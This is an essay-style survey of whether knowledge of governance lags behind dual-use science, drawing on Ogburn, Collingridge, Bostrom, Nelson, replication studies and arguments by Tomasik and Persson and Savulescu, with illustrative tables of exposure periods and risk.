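# Uneven progress across the sciences and the governance of dual-use research

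## The claim that some sciences run ahead of others

Since the nineteenth century, physics, chemistry, biology and computing have given people many new powers over the material world. The study of institutions, cooperation and risk has grown too, but many writers have argued that it has grown more slowly and that the gap is itself dangerous. In its simplest form, the claim is that power over nature grows faster than the ability to use it well. Tomasik's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* opens with Isaac Asimov's remark that "science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom".

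The claim matters most for dual-use research, whose results people can use both to help and to do serious harm. Nuclear fission is the standard example. Badash (1986) recounts that scientists in 1939 almost immediately saw it as a likely way to harness atomic energy, and that the discovery inspired fears as well as hopes. To use such results safely, a society needs governance knowledge, or knowledge of how to make a technology safe in use. This covers risk assessment, institutions, law, verification (checking that the parties to an agreement keep it) and strategy between states. For example, it includes a procedure for inspectors to confirm that nobody has diverted a reactor's fuel into weapons, but not the design of the reactor.

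### Three versions of the claim

Writers often conflate three claims. The first is that researchers understand atoms and cells better than they understand wars and panics, and that this gap between natural and social science is growing. The second is that law and institutions lag behind technology. A legislature may know which rule would help and still take decades to pass it, so this lag doesn't require ignorance. The third, a moral claim, is that people have acquired the means to do great harm without becoming wiser or more restrained.

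Each version of the claim implies a different remedy. A government that thinks its social science is behind can pay for more of it. If the trouble lies in law, more research may do little, and the useful work is drafting, persuading and negotiating. Neither remedy would satisfy someone who thinks the fault is in human character. The versions also differ in how easily they can be tested. Inventions and statutes have dates, so anyone can check how long a law took to follow an invention. Comparing the progress of physics with that of sociology requires a measure that fits both, which is much harder to find. The moral version is close to untestable, though it may still be true, because there is no accepted scale for comparing moral judgement across decades.

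The version about institutions is probably the most common today. *The growing gap between physical and social technologies* (Marshall, 2018) describes a two-week working group at the Santa Fe Institute, an American research centre, on how political, economic and cultural systems lag behind the conditions that new machines create. Its terms match those of the economist Richard Nelson, who distinguished physical technologies (ways of handling matter) from social technologies (ways of dividing and coordinating human work).

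### Ogburn and cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn gave this version its classic form in *Social Change* (1922), which introduced the phrase "cultural lag", according to *Sociology and Scientism*. Ogburn distinguished material culture (houses, factories, machines, raw materials) from adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions. Material culture usually changes first. Cultural lag is the delay before adaptive culture catches up, during which the old rules fit the new conditions badly. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* summarizes his view as being that most of what people call social problems are symptoms of such lags.

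His main example was compensation for injuries at work. In an economy of farms and hand tools, accidents were few, and the common law of negligence, which made the party at fault pay, dealt with them tolerably well. Machine industry multiplied the accidents, and employers gained three strong defences in court: that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, that the worker's own carelessness had contributed, or that a fellow worker had caused the injury. State legislatures later weakened these defences, but not enough. Liability insurers in New York reported paying for only one in every eight injuries in the first decade of the twentieth century. Lawsuits were replaced by compensation laws, which pay injured workers more or less automatically.

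Ogburn measured the lag between the need for workers' compensation laws and their adoption. Before 1910, American states had only a few narrow or short-lived compensation laws, but 42 of the 48 had one by 1921, and he dated the change to about 1915. He had no accident statistics for dating the need, so he looked at iron and coal output, railway mileage, the growth of towns and the number of industrial workers. He concluded that the need had arisen between 1850 and 1870, which gives a lag of about half a century. Assuming the accident rates of the 1910s applied throughout, he estimated that about 300,000 men in industrial occupations died in accidents between 1870 and 1910.

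The earlier date is the weak point, because it marks when Ogburn thought the country ought to have had a law, and a different judgement about what industry could afford would move it. Any attempt to measure a lag has this difficulty. Ogburn also reports that Germany and Austria passed compensation laws in the 1880s, and that Britain, France and several others followed in the 1890s. American legislators therefore had working models to copy for the last 25 years or more of the lag but did not adopt them, and better social science would not obviously have made them act sooner.

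Ogburn thought lag could be avoided if people worked out an adaptation before the material change arrived, though this would take "a very high degree of planning, prediction and control". He expected lags to pile up, because material culture accumulates at an increasing rate. He also saw that the question had a biological side. A 1924 review, also titled *Social Change*, describes the last part of his book as taking up the vital question of whether culture has moved too fast for the unchanging nature of man. That question is closer to the moral version, which a clergyman preached on five years after Ogburn's book.

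### From a sermon in Leeds to the National Science Foundation

In September 1927 the British Association for the Advancement of Science had been meeting in Leeds, and the Bishop of Ripon, Dr. Burroughs, preached in the parish church there (*Bishop's Hint to Scientists*). Time's *At Leeds* quotes him as suggesting that human happiness, "outside of scientific circles", would not necessarily suffer if every physical and chemical laboratory closed for ten years and the energy went into learning how to live together. The New York Times doubted he was serious. The physicist Sir Oliver Lodge said the Bishop reminded him of his grandmother, who had been alarmed by trains going 40 miles an hour. Sir Arthur Keith, the Association's president, had just given an address defending Darwin, and in the newspaper report *No Rest* he called the sermon a bitter attack on it.

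The Spectator's *The British Association* (1927) followed the Bishop's wording more closely. It pointed out that the sermon did not mention Darwinism and that the Bishop had exempted all physiological research from his proposed holiday. He had argued that human nature could not yet safely use the powers that science kept adding to it. The article judged the proposal impractical but found the idea behind it respectable, namely that research was overactive compared with the more important work of "remaking" man. So the Bishop held the moral version of the claim, and his complaint was about the balance between fields. Lodge's joke about the trains answered a complaint about speed in general, which the Bishop had not quite made.

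After 1945 the argument moved into the universities, and its emphasis shifted from character to knowledge. Commentary's *The Study of Man* (1946) contrasted the famous atomic bombs, radar and DDT with the wartime work of the social sciences, which even careful magazine readers knew almost nothing about. The Harvard Crimson's *Weak Sister Science* (1947) described Hiroshima as a jolt to students of social science, because it showed how far technical skill had moved ahead of people's understanding of their own "perversity". The remark mixes two versions of the claim, one about knowledge of perversity, which is a matter for psychologists, and one about perversity itself, which is a matter for moralists. Phelps's *What the Physical Scientists need from the Social Scientists* also began with the first atomic explosion, on which the United States had gambled two billion dollars. The sociologist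 Hornell Hart drew the most direct conclusion, that social science had to accelerate because destructive power was accelerating.

These appeals had an early test when Congress was planning a permanent agency to fund research. Koontz (1946), in *The Social Sciences in the National Science Foundation*, suggested that his fellow historians might want to get involved. Congress established the National Science Foundation in 1950, and within about a decade it had become a respected supporter of physics, chemistry and biology. Social science was less welcome. According to a University of Toronto account of Mark Solovey's history of the agency, some politicians and some of the foundation's own leaders thought the subject too biased and subjective. The Social Science Research Council's *The Effect of Sponsorship upon Social Science Research* offers one reason, which is that everyone feels somewhat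 expert on society and is slower to accept findings about it as objective. At least some of the gap in resources therefore came from decisions that people could have made differently.

### Why waiting for evidence is costly

A government that values and funds knowledge about governance must still decide when to act. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out the difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). For example, a city could have planned around cars cheaply in 1900, when nobody could foresee the smog, but could do so only at great expense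 once its suburbs depended on them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political mechanism, in which groups with an interest in keeping the technology gather around it and obstruct control.

The dilemma is a problem for anyone who hopes to do the social science first, because some of a technology's effects can be learned only by using it. Collingridge therefore advised keeping mistakes correctable by retaining several technical options, preferring many small units to a few very large ones, and choosing designs that tolerate error. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

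### From speed to order

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a different response. He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. Governments have more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. He therefore recommended differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. The order matters because a secret is very hard to contain once many parties share it.

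Bostrom's proposal concerned technologies. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, writing about the risks of artificial intelligence, widened it to "differential intellectual progress" and treated Bostrom's idea as a special case. Alignment Forum's *Differential Intellectual Progress* quotes their definition: "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". The wider term covers philosophy and basic science, and it can include governance knowledge, which a list of vaccines and sensors does not obviously include. The neutral term is "differential progress", which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues considered for their own proposal before choosing a narrower one. It means a change in the relative speed or order of advances, rather than in their overall speed. If a vaccine arrives before the method for making a virus more contagious, when it would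 otherwise have come after, that is differential progress even if the total amount of research stays the same.

The claim about uneven progress also differs here from the complaint that science as a whole is too fast. The difference shows in the exposure period, the years between the arrival of a dangerous capability and that of adequate means to govern it. If the capability takes *c* years of work at today's pace and the means of governing it take *g* years, then at *s* times today's pace the exposure period is (*g* − *c*)/*s*. The figures below are invented, with *c* at 20 and *g* at 35.

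| What changes | Capability arrives | Means to govern it arrive | Exposure period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 35 | 15 years |
| All work at half speed | Year 40 | Year 70 | 30 years |
| All work at double speed | Year 10 | Year 17.5 | 7.5 years |
| Only governance work speeds up | Year 20 | Year 25 | 5 years |
| Only laboratory work doubles in speed | Year 10 | Year 35 | 25 years |

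Slowing everything equally lengthens the exposure period, although it also postpones the danger. Bostrom relied on the opposite effect when he argued that superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human, would speed up progress in nanotechnology and so shorten the vulnerable period between the arrival of dangerous replicators and that of defences against them. But the benefit disappears if governance cannot keep up. Elections, treaty negotiations and the accumulation of accident records depend largely on calendar time, and the more governance relies on them, the closer the world comes to the case in the last row. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the same issue on a larger scale. It argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers could compress decades of technological development into years or months, and might also supply better tools for coordination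 and government. The main question is how far those tools could shorten the political part of the work.

Historical cases can help test this claim only where the dates are reliable enough to show what people knew about a technology's danger, when they knew it, and what they lacked when the capability arrived. They may have lacked an understanding of the risk, an institution with the authority to act, or the willingness to use what they had. The answers differ for the atomic bomb, nuclear power, the research pauses that biologists called, gain-of-function experiments (which give an organism new or stronger properties), cryptography and AI-assisted research. If people understood the risk and nobody acted, the case supports the version of the claim about institutions and weakens the version about social science. If a defence was ready before the threat, as cryptographers have tried to arrange,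 the case is evidence that the lag is not inevitable.

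## Why some sciences advance faster

If laboratory science does advance faster than the study of institutions, the reason matters, because money and attention could close a gap caused by neglect but would do much less about one caused by the subject matter. Richard Nelson, the economist who distinguished physical from social technologies, returned to this question in several papers. *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) pointed out that doctors had learned to cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer, while it was unclear whether schools had become much better at educating children over the previous century. Nelson also doubted that business managers had improved much, despite all the books on management.

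### How practice and understanding grow together

Nelson uses "know-how" to mean both the practices people use to meet their wants, such as the movements of a surgeon's hands, and the understanding they draw on, such as the surgeon's knowledge of the heart. He argues that practice and understanding evolve together. Engineers and doctors who want to improve a technique nearly always try things they don't fully understand, and they can only learn which ones work by using them. A successful attempt gives researchers something to explain. Their explanation helps the next inventor choose promising directions, and it often leads to better ways of testing. With a wind tunnel, for example, an aircraft designer can compare wing shapes without building a whole aircraft for each.

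This process is fast only when trials are cheap and other people can reliably copy a success. For trials to be cheap, people usually need to be able to run them in a laboratory or a pilot plant and trust the results to hold in real use. Copying matters because if a new seed grew well only under the care of the scientist who bred it, farmers would gain nothing from it and other breeders could not improve it.

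The usual view is that some technologies advance quickly because they have a strong science behind them. Nelson agrees that the two go together, but suggests that the cause also runs the other way, and that a strong applied science develops where a technique is easy to experiment on. He offers this as a conjecture, and his evidence comes mostly from case histories, such as that of aeronautical engineering.

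### Medicine compared with education

Medicine and education make a good comparison because both try to help individuals, and in both the patient or pupil has to take part. In the eighteenth century James Lind tested possible remedies for scurvy on sailors and found that citrus fruit prevented it. Nelson (2007), in *How Medical Know-how Progresses*, treats this as a typical medical advance, narrow and practical. Nobody knew about vitamins at the time, but the finding could still spread because almost anyone can follow an instruction to drink lime juice. In Nelson's view, most treatments that work well are substances or objects that a doctor can specify exactly and whose effects depend little on the surroundings. Researchers can also try many of them on animals first.

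When a new way of teaching reading succeeds in one school, it may be unclear which part of the teaching made the difference. Another school will have different pupils and a different teacher, and the lasting effects may take years to appear. Nelson reports that experimenters have often announced successes in specially chosen schools that other schools then found hard to duplicate. Large statistical studies find strong correlations, for instance between pupils' results and their parents' income, but a head teacher cannot change the parents' income. The studies also find that experienced teachers get better results, without showing what those teachers do differently.

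Nelson cites a 1999 report by the US National Research Council, which advised that pupils come to class with preconceptions and may not grasp new ideas unless the teaching engages with those preconceptions. This is useful to know, but unlike the advice about lime juice, it leaves the teacher to work out what to do. Brain science offers more exact findings, but Nelson thinks they are exact because the experiments are so far removed from a classroom.

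Medicine has slow areas too. Nelson sees little difference between education and the treatment of obesity, where doctors cannot separate a treatment's effect from the effects of everything else a patient does. By contrast, surgeons now treat cataracts by replacing the clouded lens with a plastic one, an advance that owed hardly anything to a better understanding of the eye. So how easily a practice can be tested and copied seems to predict progress better than the profession it belongs to.

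### Physical and social technologies

A heart operation depends on both physical technologies, such as instruments and anaesthetics, and the social technology of teamwork. In *Physical and Social Technologies, and Their Evolution*, Nelson argues that social technologies are much harder for societies to improve, and compares two innovations of each kind.

His physical examples are hybrid corn and the polio vaccine. American farmers could first buy hybrid seed in the 1920s. A farmer could see how it did on a neighbour's land, then buy the same brand and grow it the same way. By the 1950s virtually all corn growers used it. With polio, scientists had identified the three viruses responsible by 1949, and Jonas Salk soon made a vaccine from killed virus. In a large double-blind trial, where neither doctors nor patients knew who had received the vaccine, the vaccinated groups had substantially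 fewer cases. Albert Sabin later made a vaccine from weakened live virus, which proved no more dangerous in tests. It could be taken by mouth and probably protected people for longer, so most countries soon switched to it.

Nelson's examples of social technologies were quality circles and the multidivisional company. Quality circles are small groups of workers who meet regularly to look for ways to improve the product. American firms took the idea from Japan in the early 1980s, but every firm did it differently, and nobody agreed on how to measure success. Almost all the statistical studies found no significant effect, and interest faded after the mid-1980s. The multidivisional company, which gives each division its own products and departments, dates from the early twentieth century and is still standard. Nelson knew of no serious research showing that firms had made the form significantly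 more efficient in the previous fifty years.

Nelson's four cases cannot prove his argument, because he chose them himself. Many physical inventions fail, and comparing a famous vaccine with a management fad is bound to favour the vaccine. Nelson admits that nobody can measure the benefits of better quality management, and he calls his conclusion a safe bet. His remark about law matters more for governance. Firms can try different arrangements side by side, but a law applies to everyone it covers at the same time, leaving nobody to compare them with. Much governance knowledge concerns social technologies of this kind, such as licensing rules, inspection systems and treaties.

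### Six conditions on test results

*Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* (Spescha, 2026) breaks the ability to test into six parts. Three concern the quality of results, which should be true (free of systematic error), certain (not altered by small changes in the set-up), and detailed enough to show what to change next. The other three concern quantity. Results should come fast and cost little, and the work should be parallel, so that many people can repeat and vary a test at the same time. Spescha holds that all six are necessary and that strength in one only partly makes up for weakness in another. For example, fast results can compensate for some noise, but nobody learns anything if there is too much.

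Experiments on physical objects tend to produce more reliable evidence because researchers can check what philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses, the background assumptions behind every test. If a test assumes that the thermometer is accurate and the sample is clean, researchers can recalibrate the thermometer or prepare a new sample. An economist working with existing data also makes assumptions, perhaps that two groups of workers were alike before a law changed, but the analysis produces a neat estimate even if those assumptions are wrong.

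Spescha's laboratory example is the search for brain substances at the Salk Institute in California, which Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described in 1979. Biologists gave test organisms either a control substance or a new one and recorded the difference. If the new substance looked promising, they tried to purify its natural counterpart from the brain and ran the tests again. They accepted the finding only if the two sets of results matched repeatedly. The table applies the six conditions to this work and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an example Spescha does not use. Since 1970 the treaty has committed member states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspections. The question is whether fewer states have nuclear weapons because of it.

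| Condition | Salk Institute tests | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| True | The control shows what happens without the new substance | Nobody can observe the same decades without the treaty, and states that never wanted the weapons could join at little cost |
| Certain | One test is noisy, but repetition and the purified substance expose false results | History ran once, and the answer depends on which states an analyst thinks were tempted |
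| Detailed | The strength of each response helps to guide the next test | A count of nuclear-armed states doesn't separate the effect of inspections from that of alliances or cost |
| Fast | Results come quickly enough for many rounds | A state's restraint may take decades to become clear |
| Cheap | A failed test wastes some materials and time | A failed treaty could contribute to a nuclear war |
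| Parallel | Biologists run many tests side by side | Nearly every state belongs to the same treaty |

The treaty as a whole fails all six conditions, but some of its parts come much closer to meeting them. Engineers can test a tamper-proof seal or a radiation detector in a laboratory as often as they like. Inspectors can practise in exercises where one team hides material and another looks for it. Nobody can run tests like this on how governments would respond to discovering a serious violation, because that depends on who is in power and what else they want at the time.

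### The advantages of building something that works

Spescha argues that fields that build devices, in which he includes software, have four further advantages. The first is that a device contains most of its own background assumptions, so if an engineer wrongly believes that a material is strong enough, the prototype breaks. Another is that a working device gives a clear signal. Here Spescha draws on a problem that the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. Scientists trust a result if the apparatus works properly, but at the frontier they may have no way of knowing that it works properly except that it gives the right result. An aircraft that flies settles whether flight is possible, even for people who thought it wasn't.

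A working device is also evidence for all the assumptions behind it at once, but when a device fails, engineers have to find out which assumption was wrong. Finally, the parts of a device have to fit together, so the work of many people accumulates. Social scientists who study the same question, by contrast, often use different designs, data and settings, and their results may contradict one another. Spescha thinks these advantages explain why computing, robotics and AI advance so quickly.

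The claim about assumptions is too strong if it means that a device's success confirms the whole theory behind it. Lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone could explain why. Spescha accepts that false assumptions may sometimes cancel each other out, and he expects the right theory to emerge only after many variations of a device.

Dual-use research poses a further difficulty because a device can work well and still be dangerous. A nuclear reactor that supplies a city with electricity clearly works, but this is little evidence about the risk of an accident that might happen once in many thousands of years of operation. Spescha recommends testing prototypes in the worst or the most representative conditions. Engineers can do this for a pump or a valve, but they cannot melt down a hundred full-size reactors to study how they fail. Some of the knowledge needed for governance is therefore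 hard to obtain even when the technology is entirely physical, because it concerns rare events that nobody wants to cause.

### Measuring the difference between fields

Nelson and Spescha both start from the belief that the natural sciences have advanced faster. Since there is no common unit of progress, researchers have looked for indirect signs, such as how far scientists in a field agree. In *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli and Glänzel (2013) tested the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte's ranking of the sciences by the complexity of what they study. They took 28,893 papers published in 12 disciplines at the beginning of 2012 and measured features that should reflect agreement. For example, where scientists agree on the basics, a paper needs less space for justification, and papers on the same problem should cite the same recent work.

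With a few exceptions, biology ranked between the physical and the social sciences, and molecular biology was closer to physics than ecology and zoology were. The change from natural to social science looks gradual rather than sharp. The order was not perfect, since papers in psychology and psychiatry shared less literature than papers in economics, even though economists study larger systems. Some of the measures may also reflect money or custom, because rich fields can afford bigger teams and sociologists may learn to write long papers. Fanelli and Glänzel reply that no single author controls how much the papers in a whole field share references.

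In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) looked for disagreement directly by searching nearly four million articles from 2000 to 2015 for sentences that cited other work and contained phrases such as "no consensus". Pairs of coders read more than 3,000 sentences to check the method, and the team kept only the search terms that found real disagreement at least 80% of the time.

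| Field | Share of citing sentences that signal disagreement |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

Between 2000 and 2015 the rate fell by 35% in the physical sciences and engineering but by only 5% in the social sciences and humanities. Some of the difference is an artefact, because political scientists often study debates and conflicts, and the search counted some sentences describing them. Palaeontology and fields related to astronomy had high rates for natural sciences. Researchers in these fields cannot experiment on living dinosaurs or distant planets, so the difficulty of testing explains these exceptions better than a simple division between natural and social sciences does.

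Agreement is a poor measure of progress because a whole field can agree on a mistake. Replication, in which researchers test a published claim again with new evidence, is a better measure of reliability. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replication attempts for 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Success rates ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across six disciplines, including psychology and economics, but the differences were too uncertain to rank them. Under 13 different measures of success, the overall rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Earlier projects in the social and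 behavioural sciences also found that about half of the claims they tested replicated.

The same research programme tested what Spescha calls certainty. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), at least five independent analysts reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers, each making their own reasonable choices. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave almost the same numerical result as the original, although 74% led to the same conclusion. Because the analysts of each paper used the same data, the differences came from their choices and not from changes in society.

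### Exceptions to the ranking

Cancer research may not be clearly more reliable than social science, even though the ranking puts laboratory biology higher. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The project managed to repeat only 50 experiments from 23 papers. The data needed to calculate the size of the original effects were publicly available for just four of the 193. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 50 experiments covered 158 separate effects. The Center for Open Science puts the success rate in cancer biology at about half, as in psychology. Peter Rodgers and Andy Collings, editors at the journal eLife, concluded in *What have we learned?* (2021) that the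 field was less reproducible than it should be. A small selection of prominent papers can't show that cancer biology and psychology are equally reliable, but it does show that experimenting on cells in a dish doesn't guarantee sound results.

Mistakes may survive longer in some sciences than in others. Fanelli and Glänzel mention the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön, whose duplicated graphs were discovered in less than a year, and the social psychologist Diederik Stapel, who fabricated results unchallenged for about 20 years. Two frauds prove little, but they illustrate how errors should come to light sooner in a field where other researchers quickly try to build on each result. Cancer biology loses much of that advantage when papers omit what others need to repeat the work.

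Particle physics stands near the top of the usual ranking, yet it has slowed down. In the early twentieth century, physicists built small, cheap instruments and could alter them at will. According to Spescha, accelerators have since become so large that experiments that once took months now take many years, or even decades from the first plans to reliable results. Some areas have had no important new data for decades, while theories have multiplied. The cost also pushes physicists towards confirming what theory predicts, because a huge machine has to produce results. Other physicists still work in small teams with manageable equipment, so the slowdown seems to come from the scale of particle physics experiments.

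Some social science also works well. In 1994 the United States began auctioning radio frequencies under rules that economists had helped design. Researchers had tested such rules in laboratory experiments with paid volunteers. Auction rules can be written down completely and copied exactly, and the prices appear within days or weeks. In field trials, researchers introduce a programme in randomly chosen places and compare them with the rest. Mexico did this in the late 1990s with payments to poor families whose children attended school. Enrolment rose, and many other countries adopted similar programmes. Such a trial is similar in design to the polio trial, though it usually takes years and its result may depend on local conditions.

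### Is the slowness inherent or a matter of choice?

The best argument that social science is inherently slow to advance begins with the variety of what it studies. *Social and Natural Sciences Differ in Their Research Strategies* contrasts disciplines whose basic problems are the same everywhere with disciplines whose problems vary from place to place. Electrons are the same in every country, for example, but parliaments differ. Nelson adds that many human needs remain unmet even though anyone who found a much better way to meet them could earn large profits, so a lack of demand cannot be the whole explanation.

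People could also make society easier to study in ways that they do not want to. Nelson's examples include giving drugs to children who seem likely to disrupt a class and jailing parents whose children skip school. Either measure would make schools more uniform, so experiments in them would be easier to interpret. Most people would rather accept slower progress, and this limit on research is likely to remain in a free society.

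Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson drew practical advice from this view in 2008. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they argued that research can solve a social problem quickly when a technology itself provides most of the causal link between the problem and its solution, when people can agree on whether it works, and when researchers already have a standard core to improve. Vaccines meet all three rules. When a problem does not meet them, Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to expect slow results and a significant chance of failure.

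Some sciences may lag partly because of avoidable choices about money and method. Drug companies neglected some tropical diseases because the patients were poor, and Congress was unenthusiastic about including social science in the National Science Foundation. Poor research habits also do damage. Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, examined 2,434 papers that tested a hypothesis and found that the share reporting support for it rose from the physical to the social sciences. Harder subjects should not produce more successes, so this pattern suggests that bias has more influence on results in the social sciences.

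Some of these habits can change. In the Center for Open Science results, only 24% of 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences had data available. When authors had shared both their data and their code, other researchers could approximately reproduce 91% of the papers they tested, compared with 38% when they had to rebuild the data from public sources. Sharing may not explain the whole difference, because careful authors may be more willing to share. Experts correctly predicted whether claims would replicate in more than three-quarters of cases, so much of the information about weak findings already existed. Many journals have tightened their rules since 2018, and newer papers may do better.

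Both answers are partly right. Better methods would improve almost any study of institutions, and more money would pay for trials where trials are possible, including trials of inspection equipment and laboratory safety procedures. But neither would let researchers observe what would have happened under a different treaty. How much they can learn about a rule's effects therefore depends heavily on how it comes into force. If a hundred laboratories adopt a safety procedure at different times, researchers can compare their accident records before and after, but they lose that comparison if every state adopts the procedure on the same day.

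## The argument that uneven progress is dangerous, and its critics

A difference in speed between two sciences does no harm by itself. Astronomers may have learned far more in the past century than researchers on education, but this has not put anyone in danger. The gap matters when the faster science supplies the means of doing serious harm and the slower one would have supplied the means of preventing it. The argument that uneven progress is dangerous therefore needs several premises:

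1. Some research gives people new means of doing great harm, and these means usually remain available once they exist.
2. Governance knowledge, applied by working institutions, can make a disaster much less likely.
3. Dangerous capabilities tend to arrive before adequate means of governing them, which leaves an exposure period.
4. Each year of the exposure period carries some chance of catastrophe, so a longer period is more dangerous.
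5. People can change the relative speed or order of the two kinds of progress, at an acceptable cost.

If all five premises are true, societies should speed up governance knowledge relative to dangerous capabilities. It doesn't follow that research as a whole should slow down, although some people who accept the premises think much of it should.

### Tomasik's case

Tomasik gives the fullest statement of the argument. He thinks faster progress in technology is probably harmful on balance and faster progress in social science is probably beneficial. In his view, the humanities and the pure natural sciences can also help, but less for the same effort. He worries most that fast development will create extremely powerful tools, above all AI, before people have worked out how to use them well.

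Tomasik's own priority is to reduce suffering, but he argues that people with other values should mostly agree with him. In an arms race, each team is under pressure to build something that can win, even if it is worse than the team would have liked and ignores what everyone else wants. With more time, the teams could reach a compromise that leaves all of them better off. He admits that wisdom doesn't always benefit everyone. For example, a more educated public might build more disaster shelters, which he would probably oppose because they make it more likely that humanity will colonize space and spread suffering there.

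Tomasik supports the argument by imagining that medieval people had developed technology so fast that they came close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but he thinks they would still have made worse decisions than people today, because they would have missed centuries of improvement in philosophy, politics and social norms. The example keeps the technology the same and changes only how long people have had to prepare for it.

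The strength of the argument depends on where wisdom comes from. If medieval governments were bad mainly because most people were poor and could not read, rapid development might have given them much of what they lacked. Tomasik also relies on a nearly steady historical trend towards better institutions. He mentions the counterargument that conditions are fairly good now and a long wait might include another cold war.

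Tomasik allows many exceptions. The internet, for example, made Wikipedia possible, which spread knowledge that helps people make better decisions. General education speeds up technology as well as wisdom, so its net effect is unclear. He is more confident that faster computer hardware is harmful, partly because it would leave less time to prepare for advanced AI and let more groups join the race to build it. He compares his generalizations to statements about the average difference between two groups that overlap heavily. The generalizations might help a government decide whether to fund more engineering courses, but anyone judging a particular project should look at what that project would do.

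He also warns against selective restraint, because if only cautious people slowed down, they would have less influence over the result.

### The moral version of the argument

Tomasik mostly wants more knowledge, reflection and cooperation. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), place more of the blame on human nature. They argue that moral psychology evolved when people lived in small groups with simple tools, so nobody could do much harm to distant strangers. People still care most about those close to them and about the near future. They feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and their sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. These tendencies are a poor fit for a world where a few people might be able to make a deadly pathogen, or where a billion people each contribute slightly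 to climate change.

Persson and Savulescu add that it is generally easier to do harm than an equal amount of good. Almost any driver could kill several people by steering into a crowd, while few people ever have the chance to save as many. An increase in everyone's power therefore raises the danger even if most people use it well. They recommend moral education and research into biomedical ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. In a 2008 paper they had warned that making people cleverer without making them more moral would increase the danger by speeding up science.

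The philosopher John Harris objected that treatments meant to improve people morally could threaten their freedom to choose wrongly, and argued that moral improvement comes largely through reasoning. A drug that reliably changed people's moral dispositions would itself be a dual-use technology, since a government could use it to make its citizens obedient. People with much the same inherited psychology have lived in both violent and peaceful societies, so institutions seem able to achieve a good deal without any change in human nature.

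### How risk builds up over the exposure period

The longer the exposure period, the greater the chance of catastrophe. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a technology brings a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until adequate governance arrives. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of catastrophe is about 9.6% over 10 years and about 18% over 20 years.

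Delaying the technology can shorten the period, but only if governance knowledge keeps growing during the delay. The table compares four cases, again with invented dates.

| Case | Technology arrives | Adequate governance arrives | Exposure period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 years | 18.2% |
| Ten-year delay, and governance work continues | Year 30 | Year 40 | 10 years | 9.6% |
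| Ten-year delay, and governance work continues at half speed | Year 30 | Year 45 | 15 years | 14.0% |
| Ten-year delay, but people can learn to govern the technology only by living with it | Year 30 | Year 50 | 20 years | 18.2% |

In the last case, the delay postpones the danger without reducing it. This is a numerical version of the Collingridge dilemma. Most technologies probably fall between the extremes.

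The calculation also assumes that every year is equally dangerous. If the yearly chance were instead 1.8% for the first ten years and 0.2% for the next ten, the total would still be about 18%, but bringing governance forward by ten years would remove only the safer decade and lower the chance of catastrophe only to about 17%. Imperfect precautions on the first day would then reduce the risk more than an excellent treaty ten years later. Even with a constant risk, halving the yearly chance for 20 years lowers the total risk almost exactly as much as halving the period.

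Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks, in *Superintelligence* (2014), further limits the calculation. A state risk, such as that of an asteroid strike, comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. A transition risk comes from making a change, and its size may have little to do with how long the change takes. Bostrom's example is a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. Many technologies involve both kinds of risk. The first release of a self-spreading organism would carry a transition risk, while living in a world where hundreds of laboratories could make one would carry a state risk.

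Yearly percentages describe only state risks. Governance knowledge can reduce a transition risk only if it comes before the change. The order of discoveries therefore matters even more for transition risks, and the overall speed of progress may matter less.

### Does progress in all fields rise together?

One objection is that the fields are too closely connected for anyone to speed up one without the others. Richer societies have usually had better schools, more capable governments and more research of every kind. Social scientists use computers that physicists and engineers made possible. On this view, trying to hold back technology would also hold back the wisdom that is supposed to control it.

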